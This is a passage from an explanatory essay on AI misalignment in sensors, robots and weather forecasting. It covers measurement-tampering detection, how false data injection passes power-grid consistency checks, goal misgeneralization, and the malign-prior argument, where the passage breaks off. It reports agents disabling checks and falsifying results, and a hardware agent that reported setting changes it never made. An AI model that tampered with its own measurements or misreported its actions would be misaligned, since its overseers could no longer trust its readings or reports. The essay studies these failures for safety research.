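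The essay *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* is more hopeful about extra sensors whose readings play no part in the planner's objective. The planner gains nothing by faking these readings, so it will not do so if it could use the effort to fake the readings that do count more reliably. A thief may want to fool every sensor that a person might look at, so these extra sensors may work better against an AI system's own tampering than against an outside attacker. They would gradually lose this advantage if developers kept checking them and adjusting the system until the readings looked right.

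### Searching for tampering inside a model

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes an experimental version of the vault. In one of its four datasets, each example is a short computer program in which the vault is a list containing a diamond. A robber and a protector each change the program, and three measurements follow: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a printed description of the contents. In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has altered the vault so that the shine and the description always indicate a diamond. All three measurements therefore indicate that the diamond is still in the vault after the robber has taken it.

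The other datasets used programs with test cases, modified passages of text, and stories about an AI that had to meet a profit target and satisfy an auditor. Each had an easy "trusted" part with no tampering and a harder part with some. After a language model had learned to predict the measurements, the task was to use it to distinguish real successes from fake ones without seeing any labelled fakes.

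One method relied on failed tampering, as when an AI hacks only one of two cameras and their measurements disagree. It trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise such disagreements, then applied the classifier to cases where all the measurements looked good. It beat simple baselines on the vault programs, the stories and the text passages, though it was still far from perfect on the stories. No new method beat the baselines on the most realistic dataset, the programs with test cases.

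Roger and colleagues wrote most of the tampering by hand or had GPT-4 produce it, and no system was trying to avoid detection. A policy trained against such a detector would be a harder test.

Roger and colleagues drew on the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which proposed distinguishing a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that someone will tamper with the cameras. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later tried many detectors of this general kind in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores above 0.98 out of 1 on language models, but mainly for *backdoors*, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted and a trigger sets off. Backdoors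 are only a rough stand-in for tampering that a system develops by itself.

Tampering is already a practical problem in software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites cases where AI agents disabled checks in a program or falsified intermediate results. This is unusually easy in software because an agent can often edit both the program and its tests, whereas a heating controller usually can't rewrite its thermometer's software.

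### What a consistency check can establish

Physical systems have one more safeguard, which is that readings have to fit together. Power grids depend on this. A control centre collects thousands of meter readings, some of them wrong, and works out the state of the grid that fits them best. The textbook model is

*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *z* is the list of readings, *x* is the true state, *H* describes how the readings depend on the state, and *e* is the meters' error.

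In a toy grid, two lines leave a substation. One meter reads the power on line A, another reads the power on line B, and a third reads the total:

- reading 1 = A + error
- reading 2 = B + error
- reading 3 = A + B + error

The control centre finds the estimate *x̂* that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the readings and the model. The remaining gaps, *z* − *Hx̂*, are the *residuals*. If the square root of the sum of their squares exceeds a threshold, the centre concludes that a reading is bad.

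Suppose the true flows are 30 and 19 megawatts, and the threshold is 3:

| Readings (A, B, total) | Estimate (A, B) | Residuals | Overall size | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 31, 20, 48 | 30, 19 | 1, 1, −1 | 1.7 | No |
| A alone raised by 6: 37, 20, 48 | 34, 17 | 3, 3, −3 | 5.2 | Yes |
| A and total raised by 6: 37, 20, 54 | 36, 19 | 1, 1, −1 | 1.7 | No |

In the bottom row, the estimate for line A is wrong by 6 megawatts, but the residuals are exactly the same as for the honest readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this holds in general. If the false additions have the form *Hc*, where *c* is any change in the state, then the estimate shifts by *c* and the residuals become

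(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

which is what they were before.

These false readings pass the consistency check because they are the ones the meters would give, errors included, if the state really had changed by *c*. The check tests only whether the readings fit some possible state of the grid, not whether that state is the actual one. Checks based on physical laws have the same limit, since the rule that the total equals A plus B is itself a conservation law.

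Protecting one meter is not always enough. If only the total is secure, false readings that raise A and lower B by the same amount still pass. If any two of the three are secure, nobody can shift the estimate without changing the residuals. In general, the secure meters must be enough to determine the whole state.

Liu, Ning and Reiter emphasise that such an attack would be difficult. The attacker would need the grid's current configuration, which changes often and is normally available only in control centres, and would have to falsify readings from meters that are often in protected places. The proof also uses a simplified linear model that becomes inaccurate for large grids, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. The paper considers human attackers, but the algebra also applies to an AI system that can influence enough of its own meters.

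### When reality exposes a false reading

Someone who trusts physical models more can reply that false readings usually come to light sooner than flattery of a human judge, whose blind spots may never be corrected. If the vaccines are at 12 degrees, a thermometer elsewhere in the store will read 12. The compressor will have used suspiciously little electricity for a hot day, and the vaccines may later fail a laboratory test.

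*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) states part of this reply formally. It distinguishes the actual value of a quantity from its readout. A false readout changes nothing else, whereas a change in the actual process can affect everything that depends on it. An investigator can therefore tell which has happened by looking at the consequences.

A false sensor reading can change the physical system when a controller acts on it. If the thermometer that a cold store's controller uses reads too low, the controller stops cooling and the store gets warmer. An investigator then finds both a false reading and a real change in temperature.

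The reply is strongest when sensors fail independently. If a fault has a 5% chance of causing a false reading in each of three independent thermometers, the chance that all three are wrong is about one in 8,000. But if all three send their readings through one computer that has a 1% chance of falsifying them all, the risk cannot fall below 1%, however many thermometers the operator adds.

Roger and colleagues expect that overseers will mostly have only short-term consequences to go on, perhaps those that appear within a week. They think this is enough for many tasks. With an AI that runs a power plant, for example, the main worries would be concrete failures such as buying electricity instead of generating it, or hacking the electricity meters. Short-term consequences would not be enough to catch a controller that slowly wears out a turbine while every reading looks normal, or to prevent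 a single action that does irreparable damage before anyone can check the result. In the vaccine store, a laboratory test is useful only if someone runs it before a clinic uses the stock.

People also have to check the readings themselves, not just an AI system's account of them. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) tested language-model agents on real industrial equipment, where they could change settings only through a safety layer. The agents brought the controlled quantity into its target range in 12 of 14 runs. In one run, however, an agent issued no commands for more than three hours, yet reported five changes to a setting during that time, four of them with values it had supposedly read back. Twice it saw that the setting had not changed and blamed the equipment. The sensors were accurate, and an operator could have found the error by comparing the command log with the agent's reports, but not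 by reading the reports alone.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a safety engineering method to AI and describes a similar danger. In its example, an AI system flags bomb threats in online chats and also supplies the samples that its human supervisors use to check it. The system could alter a conversation so that its decision looked correct.

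A check loses some of its value once a policy trains against it. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robots, notes that one type of failure detector is reliable for a fixed policy but weaker for one that has trained against it. The survey suggests scoring each policy twice, once with the judge used in training and once with a panel of judges the policy has never encountered. A policy that has really improved should pass both. For the vaccine store, the equivalent would be a thermometer on a separate circuit whose readings never enter the reward.

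## Robots that keep their skill and pursue the wrong target

A controller can learn to pursue the wrong goal even if the reward leaves nothing out and the simulator and sensors are accurate. Training favours whatever earns a high reward in the training situations. If two goals earn the same reward there, the policy may learn either one.

*Goal misgeneralization* means that a system keeps its skills after a distribution shift but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. The two goals coincided in training, so the difference appears only after a shift that separates them.

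### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the designers' intention exactly. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still ran and jumped skilfully to the end of the level, and generally ignored the coin.

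Unlike the CoinRun agent, which scored badly on a good reward, OpenAI's boat-racing agent scored well on a bad one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin to illustrate the difference between developers specifying a goal badly and a system learning the wrong lesson from its training.

Success rates can hide this failure, because an agent that runs to the right will bump into many coins on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent collected the coin in 59% of test levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. The small difference might only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

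Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in mazes. A simulated mouse trained with cheese always in the top right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. During training, the target was always both yellow and a line, so the reward didn't distinguish colour from shape.

A policy can also learn both goals at once. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a mouse whose cheese had always been in a small region at the top right during training. The mouse went to the corner in some new mazes and to the cheese in others.

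More varied training often helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent collect coins anywhere. The maze was harder to fix, because the mouse kept relying on the corner until the cheese had appeared across a fairly large area.

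### When training rarely separates the goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of how rare the situations that separate a true goal from a proxy goal can be before training stops being reliable. The true goal might be reaching the cheese, and the proxy reaching the corner. A situation is *non-distinguishing* if every perfect way of pursuing the proxy is also perfect for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* if some perfect way of pursuing the proxy loses more than an amount *C* of the true reward.

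Let α be the share of distinguishing situations in training and β their share in use. The worrying case is a small α and a large β. Suppose the total reward in each situation lies between 0 and 1, and training stops when the policy's average is within ε of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing situations and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. The first theorem follows: if

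α ≤ ε,

then some policy that training would accept pursues the proxy perfectly in use and loses more than β*C* of the true reward on average.

For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, and training gets within 0.02 of the best average score. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so it meets that standard. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the mazes it faces after training, and it loses more than 0.8 each time it ignores the cheese, it loses more than 0.72 on average.

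The theorem guarantees that such a policy exists, but whether training finds it depends on which goal the network learns more easily. If α is zero, even perfect training does not protect against it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a lemma for this case. When two objectives have the same best policies throughout training but differ sharply elsewhere, some capable agent fits the training objective perfectly and still pursues the wrong one in new situations.

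Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to change what training optimises. The *regret* of a policy in some situation is the best possible score there minus the policy's own score. Ordinary training maximises the average score. *Minimax regret* training instead looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

minimise over policies the maximum over situations of (best score − policy's score).

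A second program, the adversary, keeps choosing the situations where the policy has the highest regret, meaning that its score falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary gives it more of those mazes.

By the second theorem, this works for any mixture of situations the policy later meets. In the basic version, the policy can see the whole maze, so an ideal policy would have zero regret in every maze. Any policy within ε of that ideal has a regret of at most ε in each maze, and therefore in any mixture of mazes.

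The researchers tested this in three small maze games, with the share of distinguishing mazes ranging from 0.001% to 10%. In two of the games, ordinary training on random mazes taught the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, about 1% was enough to teach the right goal. Adversarial training did better in most cases. In the game with the cheese in the corner, every version of adversarial training taught the right goal with 1% of distinguishing mazes, and some needed fewer.

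The best version succeeded at every share above zero, but it needed an exact calculation of the best possible score, which is rarely available outside a small game. With a realistic estimate, the same method did worse than ordinary training in a game about collecting keys to open chests. High scores were hard to reach by chance in the mazes that mattered, so the estimate probably understated the policy's regret there.

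The guarantee also assumes that designers can train in situations that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, and that the reward is correct in those situations. For example, the method works only if the adversary can move the cheese out of the corner during training.

### Robots that reach for the old place

Most vision-language-action models, the robot policies that follow written instructions, learn by imitating demonstrations. Their training uses no reward that designers could get wrong, and the demonstrations are usually correct. But if the soup can stands in the same spot in every recording, "reach for the soup" and "reach for that spot" lead to the same movements.

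Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six of these models on simulated LIBERO tasks. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, kept the instruction the same, and recorded where the gripper first closed. With five of the models, the gripper closed at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 trials and never on the object itself. With the sixth, π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, it closed at the old position in 121 of 200 trials and on the moved object in 42.

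The researchers then kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. Three models mostly went to the scene's usual target, so the new instruction made little difference. The other three, including π0.5, responded to the instruction but mostly went to where the requested object had stood in the demonstrations for that object, even though it was now somewhere else in full view of the camera.

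To find out why π0.5 sometimes succeeded, the researchers blocked parts of its network. An instruction can influence the arm by two routes. In one, the parts that process the camera image read the instruction, and the part that produces movements then reads them. In the other, the part that produces movements reads the instruction directly. This experiment used a stricter count, because in two of the five tasks the moved object stood at another object's usual place, where the arm might have gone out of habit. Ignoring successes in those two tasks leaves 29 of 200:

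| Route blocked in π0.5 | Reached the moved object (of 200) | Closed at the old place (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 |
| Both | 4 | 86 |

Blocking the image route changed the number of successes from 29, so the model had been using the image to find the moved object. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the 29 successes, so something had been working against the image. The same instruction therefore pulls the arm both towards where the object is and towards where it stood in training. In the original scenes these are the same place, and π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 trials even with the direct route blocked.

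An older model, π0, also returned to the old place, but blocking either route did not help it reach the moved object. Its internal attention did not follow the object either. It seems to have lost the ability to find the object by name, whereas π0.5 kept that ability and usually overrode it.

Zhang and colleagues used this to correct π0.5 without any retraining. At each step of generating a movement, the network calculates a velocity, *v*. Let *v*_image be the part of *v* that disappears when the image route is blocked, and *v*_direct the part that disappears when the direct route is blocked. The corrected velocity is

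*v* + 5*v*_image − *v*_direct.

Across 500 trials on ten tasks with moved objects, the model reached the target 52.6% of the time, up from 22.0%, and completed the task 40.8% of the time, up from 16.6%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The model reached the moved milk in 46 of 50 trials, up from none, but did no better with the barbecue sauce, whose name barely drew the model's attention to the right bottle.

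Real robots make the same kind of mistake. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, set up six real scenes with several objects within reach and asked for one that was not the scene's usual target:

| Model on a real robot | Completed the task with the usual object | Completed it with the requested object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 74.2% | 5.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 (from Nvidia) | 90.8% | 3.3% |

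These robots clearly still have the skill. The models' internal activity also reflected the new instruction, since a simple classifier could identify the requested object from it. Instructions still affected the models' behavior more generally. In simulation, replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success on one group of tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%.

The two studies differ on which cue π0.5 follows. In Jiang and colleagues' simulated scenes, it headed for the usual target in 86.5% of trials, while Zhang and colleagues found that it mostly went to the place where it remembered the object named in the instruction. The choice of scenes may explain part of the difference. The LIBERO tasks in question put every requested object in one of only two spots, so a model that recalls the newly requested object's usual spot will often arrive at the old target. Zhang and colleagues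 used only scenes where the two cues led to different places.

### Wrong goal, shortcut or incapacity

It is less clear that the robots have a wrong *goal*, because some of the evidence fits the simpler explanation that they cannot do the task.

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, trained models to pick up one of five objects from a simulated table when told which. They varied how far the objects could be from their usual places, and also counted how often the robot grasped anything at all. The results for SmolVLA, a small model, were:

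| Where the objects could be | Grasped the requested object | Grasped any object | Ended within 5 cm of the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| In areas of 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| In areas of 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| In areas of 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere on the table | 2% | 12% | 4% |

The researchers trained a new model for each row and tested it on the same kind of placement, so there was no distribution shift. The drop from 90% to 2% therefore doesn't show that a robot learned places instead of objects, although it resembles that failure. The model in the last row never learned the task and could rarely grasp anything. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 did not help.

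Emukpere and colleagues also tested the robot with only one object on the table. Success rose to 15%, which they take as confirmation that choosing the target is the main difficulty. But the robot still failed 85% of the time with no other object to choose, so its failures under fully random placement seem better described as a lack of skill than as pursuit of the wrong target.

A second experiment did involve a shift. The table had five small areas, and each object appeared in three of them during training. When the objects stood in those areas, the model grasped the one it was instructed to grasp in 44% of trials and any object in 57%. When they stood in the other two, so that every object and area was familiar but the combinations were new, it grasped the correct object in 0% of trials and any object in 31%, a little over half the earlier rate.

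In a result like this, or in the behaviour of the real robots, the policy may be pursuing the wrong target. It may instead have learned a *shortcut*, meaning that some cue triggers a memorised movement and the policy is not pursuing any target. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) defines a visual shortcut as an irrelevant cue, such as the camera angle, that determines what the robot does in place of the instruction.

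Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization excludes mere shortcuts. Under it, a system can misgeneralize a goal only if its behaviour is more probable for an agent optimising some reward than for a "device" following a fixed rule. The shortcut reading is natural for robots that learned by imitation, because their training rewarded them for copying movements and never for the result.

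Several experiments could separate these readings:

- *Move the old target as well.* If the robot follows it, the robot is pursuing the object. In Zhang and colleagues' swaps, most models closed the gripper on whatever stood in the old place, so if those models have a target, it is a location. In the real scenes the usual object had not moved, so the results fit either reading.
- *Block the arm's path, or push the arm aside halfway.* A policy that pursues a target should find another way to it, while a memorised movement should stall or miss.
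- *Change something that adds no skill.* If success returns, the robot was not incapable. Zhang and colleagues' correction passes this test for the milk but not for the barbecue sauce.

A further test is whether the system's choices are consistent with each other. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach particular objects in mazes, such as a red cross, and then offered them pairs of objects they had never had to choose between. They gave each object a score and assumed that

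probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

If one object scores 2 points higher than another, an agent should choose it 88% of the time. The researchers fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs, and those scores correctly predicted which object the agent would prefer in about 90% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal. These agents were not behaving randomly outside their training, but the prediction test is weaker evidence against shortcuts, because an agent simply attracted to crosses would also pass it.

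The real robots that deliver the wrong object count as misaligned whether they memorised a movement or learned a wrong goal. They make the same error skilfully almost every time, and more training on the same demonstrations would provide no signal to correct it. The distinction matters more for predicting harm. A memorised movement fails once something blocks it, while a policy with a wrong goal might work around the obstacle, even one that people put there to stop it.

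### The same failure without knowledge of people

The common cause is training data in which the intended goal coincides with something easier to learn, but the network also matters. Gerigk and colleagues trained several models on the same demonstrations of two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. Some models did whichever task usually went with the angle. SmolVLA never did, although it is much smaller than π0 and π0.5. It did follow another cue in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where it was one of the three models that followed the scene.

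This explanation doesn't require a model of people. The robots had wrongly learned to rely on where a can of soup usually stands. But they are an imperfect test, because they take instructions in human language and their networks began as models of images and text that people made. CoinRun and the mazes involve no language, but they are games. Two other robot studies help because their proxies have nothing to do with words.

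In Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, a real robot running π0 learned to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 centimetres high. It succeeded in all 30 trials at that height and in none of 30 at either 72 or 90 centimetres. The model received camera images and the position of its own arm. Because the table was always at the same height during training, the arm's position was enough to indicate when to reach and grasp. When the researchers shifted the position reading by the change in table height, the robot succeeded in all 30 trials at each of the other two heights. When they instead removed the reading and fitted wide-angle cameras, it succeeded in 30 and 29 trials.

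The zeros alone do not prove that the arm reached for the old height, because a trial also counted as a failure if the arm did nothing sensible for 30 seconds. But adjusting one number restored every success, so the robot had the skill. The task stayed the same throughout, so a misunderstood instruction cannot explain the failures.

*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) describes a simulated robot that relied on the wrong cue, time. The robot had to move a cube to a target a set number of times and then press a button. Its memory held 32 time-stamped images, spaced evenly over the task so far. When the researchers made it pause twice for five seconds while nothing else changed, success fell from 47 to 16 of 50 trials, and from 44 to 10 on a similar task, nearly always because the robot pressed the button too early. When the robot paused but the pauses were kept out of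 its memory, success returned almost to normal.

Changing only the time stamps had a similar effect. The robot stopped early when the clock ran one and a half times as fast, and made extra repetitions when the clock ran at half speed. The policy had learned something close to pressing the button after a certain number of seconds. The demonstrations had run at a steady pace, so elapsed time alone predicted the number of finished repetitions 89% of the time on the first task.

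The proxy was hard to remove even after it was identified. Adding pauses to the training data did not fix the problem and made the robot worse at counting. A model trained without time stamps still failed because images of the pause took up space in its memory. Organising the memory by events instead of time recovered at least half of the lost successes.

Designers who suspect a particular proxy can test for it by moving the can, raising the table or pausing the robot, and seeing which goal the policy follows, but they have to think of the right test first. The six models in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* had success rates between 85% and 98% on LIBERO's ordinary tasks, where objects stay close to their usual places.

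## Forecasting models and the objectives hidden in their training

Training pushes a forecasting model towards a low loss, but the forecast with the lowest loss may not be the one its users need. This can happen even though the model seems to avoid most of the problems robots have, since it doesn't handle objects or receive rewards, and people can ignore its output.

### Why squared error produces an average

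Developers train many AI weather models to minimise the squared difference between the forecast and what happens. Let *Y* be tomorrow's temperature, *m* its mean over everything that could happen given today's weather, and *x* the forecast. Writing *Y* − *x* as (*Y* − *m*) + (*m* − *x*) and squaring it gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because *Y* − *m* does, which leaves

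average of (*Y* − *x*)² = variance of *Y* + (*m* − *x*)².

The forecast doesn't affect the variance, and the last term is zero only when *x* equals *m*, so the best forecast by this measure is the mean.

Suppose there is a 90% chance of 30 degrees and a 10% chance of 40. A model trained to minimize squared error would forecast the mean, 31, a temperature that cannot occur. If a city issues a heat warning only when the forecast reaches 35, it will never issue one on such a day, although one in ten of these days reaches 40. The forecast would reach 35 only if the chance of 40 degrees were at least 50%. Training on absolute error would produce the median, 30, which would not trigger a warning either.

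The same averaging blurs forecast maps. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, with winds of 120 kilometres per hour in the town it hits and 20 in the other, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 70 in both.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), by Zhang and colleagues, compared AI models that give a single forecast with traditional models that calculate the weather from the laws of physics. The AI models predicted too few record-breaking events and underestimated their severity, especially for heat.

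Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that the comparison was between two different kinds of forecast. The usual physics-based benchmark is HRES, a high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It calculates one possible course of the weather, which in the example might be the 40-degree day. An AI model trained on squared error gives the average of all possible courses, so its forecasts are less extreme even if it has correctly learned how likely a record is.

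The choice of days also matters. The study of records judged forecasts on the occasions when a record had occurred. In the example, this would reverse the ranking:

| Forecast issued every day | Average squared error, all days | Average squared error, 40-degree days only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 100 |
| 31 | 9 | 81 |
| 35 | 25 | 25 |
| 40 | 90 | 0 |

If one day in ten reaches 40 degrees, a forecaster judged only on those hot days would do best to predict 40 every day, despite being wrong on the other nine. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. A weather service that chose its models by this score would encourage specification gaming.

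*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used several measures to score the same set of 2022 forecasts from three AI models and HRES. HRES tended to do best when only observed records counted, while the AI models generally did better on measures that also penalised false alarms. On extremes, the AI models' errors were mostly misses, and those of HRES were mostly false alarms.

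None of these measures is neutral. One of the weighted scores penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size, which favours forecasts that are cautious about predicting danger. Biegert and colleagues also found that the differences came mainly from poor calibration, meaning forecasts were too high or too low, and much less from failure to distinguish dangerous days from ordinary ones.

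### Scoring probabilities instead

A forecaster can avoid the choice between 31 and 40 by giving probabilities. A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when the forecast probabilities match the true ones. For a yes-or-no event, the standard example is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is *q*, the average score is

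*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²,

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. For the event "above 35 degrees", a forecast of 10% scores 0.09 on average, a forecast of zero scores 0.10, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

This is the same squared error that produced the forecast of 31 degrees, which hides the danger. Applied to the event instead of the temperature, it produces 10%, which the city can act on. The problem was therefore less the formula than the choice to forecast a single temperature.

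Physics-based forecasters obtain probabilities from an *ensemble*, a set of slightly different simulations called members. If five of fifty members exceed 35 degrees, the forecast probability of exceeding 35 degrees is 10%. Some newer AI models also produce ensembles. One of them, WeatherNext 2, is trained to minimise the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible temperature threshold. In the example, the true 90-to-10 forecast has an average score of 0.9, compared with 1.0 for a forecast of exactly 30 degrees and 1.8 for exactly 31.

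Wessel and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 and another AI model, GenCast, with the European centre's physics-based ensemble. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. They also tested the physics-based ensemble after a standard statistical correction:

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Brier score for records, improvement over the uncorrected physics ensemble | Records observed for each one forecast |
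|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% | About 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The first column covers forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead, and the others cover forecasts three days ahead. London on 19 July 2022 is an example of a complete miss, because every member of the physics-based ensemble predicted too low a temperature three and a half days earlier.

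The share of records that every member missed is the most striking result, but it has the same weakness as scoring only the hot days, because an ensemble with some members that run far too hot would miss no records. The corrected physics ensemble does as well as the AI models on this measure, partly by forecasting too many records. The AI models still do better on the Brier score, which penalises this, so their advantage does not depend on the choice of days.

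The AI models' advantage is well established for heat over land in 2022, the only year tested, and weather station measurements were consistent with this. The results do not cover wind, cold or rain. The AI models also still depend partly on physics, because they started from the European centre's estimate of the current weather, which relies on a physics-based system.

For tropical cyclones, the results are more mixed. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that WeatherNext 2, which they call FGN, gave a better probability forecast of the storm's position than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, and GenCast did so for 78%. But both AI models tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%. Both AI ensembles also had calibration errors.

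Squared-error averaging does not explain this, because neither model is trained to output a single average. Chalumeau and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause. Both models first learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that understates the peak winds of cyclones. Developers then trained them further on the European centre's operational data, which has stronger winds, but the models' forecast wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's.

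An overall score can hide such a fault. In tests on storms from 2021 to 2023, an earlier version of GenCast scored better near cyclones than another AI model, FourCastNet 3, although GenCast underestimated peak winds by more at short and medium range. Cyclones also cover only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, so training on a loss averaged over the whole planet does little to correct errors in them.

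### Accurate orbits and false laws of gravity

A forecasting model can also predict well without learning the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

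The researchers then gave the network some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it further to predict that force. The correct answer is Newton's law,

force ∝ (mass of sun × mass of planet) / distance².

The network's force predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit data found a different law in the network's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. Three of the five formulas did not include distance. With predictions from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

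One might object that nobody trained the network to learn about force. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits accurately by fitting ellipses, decades before Newton explained them. A network that fits curves and one that calculates gravity can both achieve low loss on positions, just as an agent that pursued the coin and one that ran to the right could both succeed in CoinRun's training levels.

Later work suggests that the network's design made much of the difference. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols. It had to learn from data that symbol 3,500 lies next to symbol 3,501, and it learned this only roughly. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in its internal map, and the network could hardly learn a law that depends on distances without representing them reliably.

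Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary continuous coordinates and added noise to its training inputs so that small errors would not build up. With a long history of positions, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the force. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time step Δ*t*

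next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²,

and gravity determines the acceleration. They are not enough to draw an ellipse, so the restriction removed the shortcut. But the researchers chose it because they already knew the law. For a system whose laws are unknown, engineers would have to guess which restriction to impose.

### Misalignment or error

The three tests for misalignment sort these cases as follows:

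| Case | Systematic? | Competent? | Would better optimisation leave it in place? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average temperature used for heat warnings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Misalignment |
| Physics-based ensemble that misses records | Yes | Yes | No, a statistical correction removes much of it | Error |
| Cyclone winds that are too weak | Yes | Yes, for position | Unclear | Undecided |
| False laws of gravity | No, they vary between samples | No, not for force | Unclear | Error |

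The averaged temperature would pass a simple check for bias because its errors cancel out over many days, and splitting them into bias and variance would make them look like pure noise. Yet on every 40-degree day the forecast is nine degrees too low and the warning is missing. A better optimiser would only bring the forecast closer to 31. As with the cold house in Brussels, this counts as misalignment only because of what the designers wanted, since 31 is the right answer for somebody who wanted the smallest squared error.

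How to classify the error in the cyclone case depends on why the predicted winds are too weak. If the training record itself understates the winds, the error resembles that of the thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, and more training on that record would not help. If the networks need more training on intense storms, the error is a lack of skill.

So forecasting models do have objectives that can go wrong. In all of these cases, though, the problem was an inaccurate forecast, and none of the models produced its forecast in order to cause a particular outcome. People can find the errors by comparing forecasts with measurements if they use a suitable score.

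### Whether a predictor could contain an agent

A more speculative worry is that a predictor trained only on physical data could come to contain an agent with its own goals. Paul Christiano made the best-known argument for this in 2016, and Mark Xu explained it in more detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

The argument is about an idealised predictor that no computer can run. It considers every possible computer program and keeps those whose output matches the data so far, such as the readings of one barometer. It then predicts the next reading by a weighted vote, where

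weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits).

A program that is 10 bits shorter than another therefore counts about a thousand times as much. These starting weights are called the *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior. The argument that it is "malign" has six steps:

1. The prior penalises long programs but not slow ones. A program that simulates a whole universe from its beginning may be shorter than one that describes a single weather station and its surroundings.
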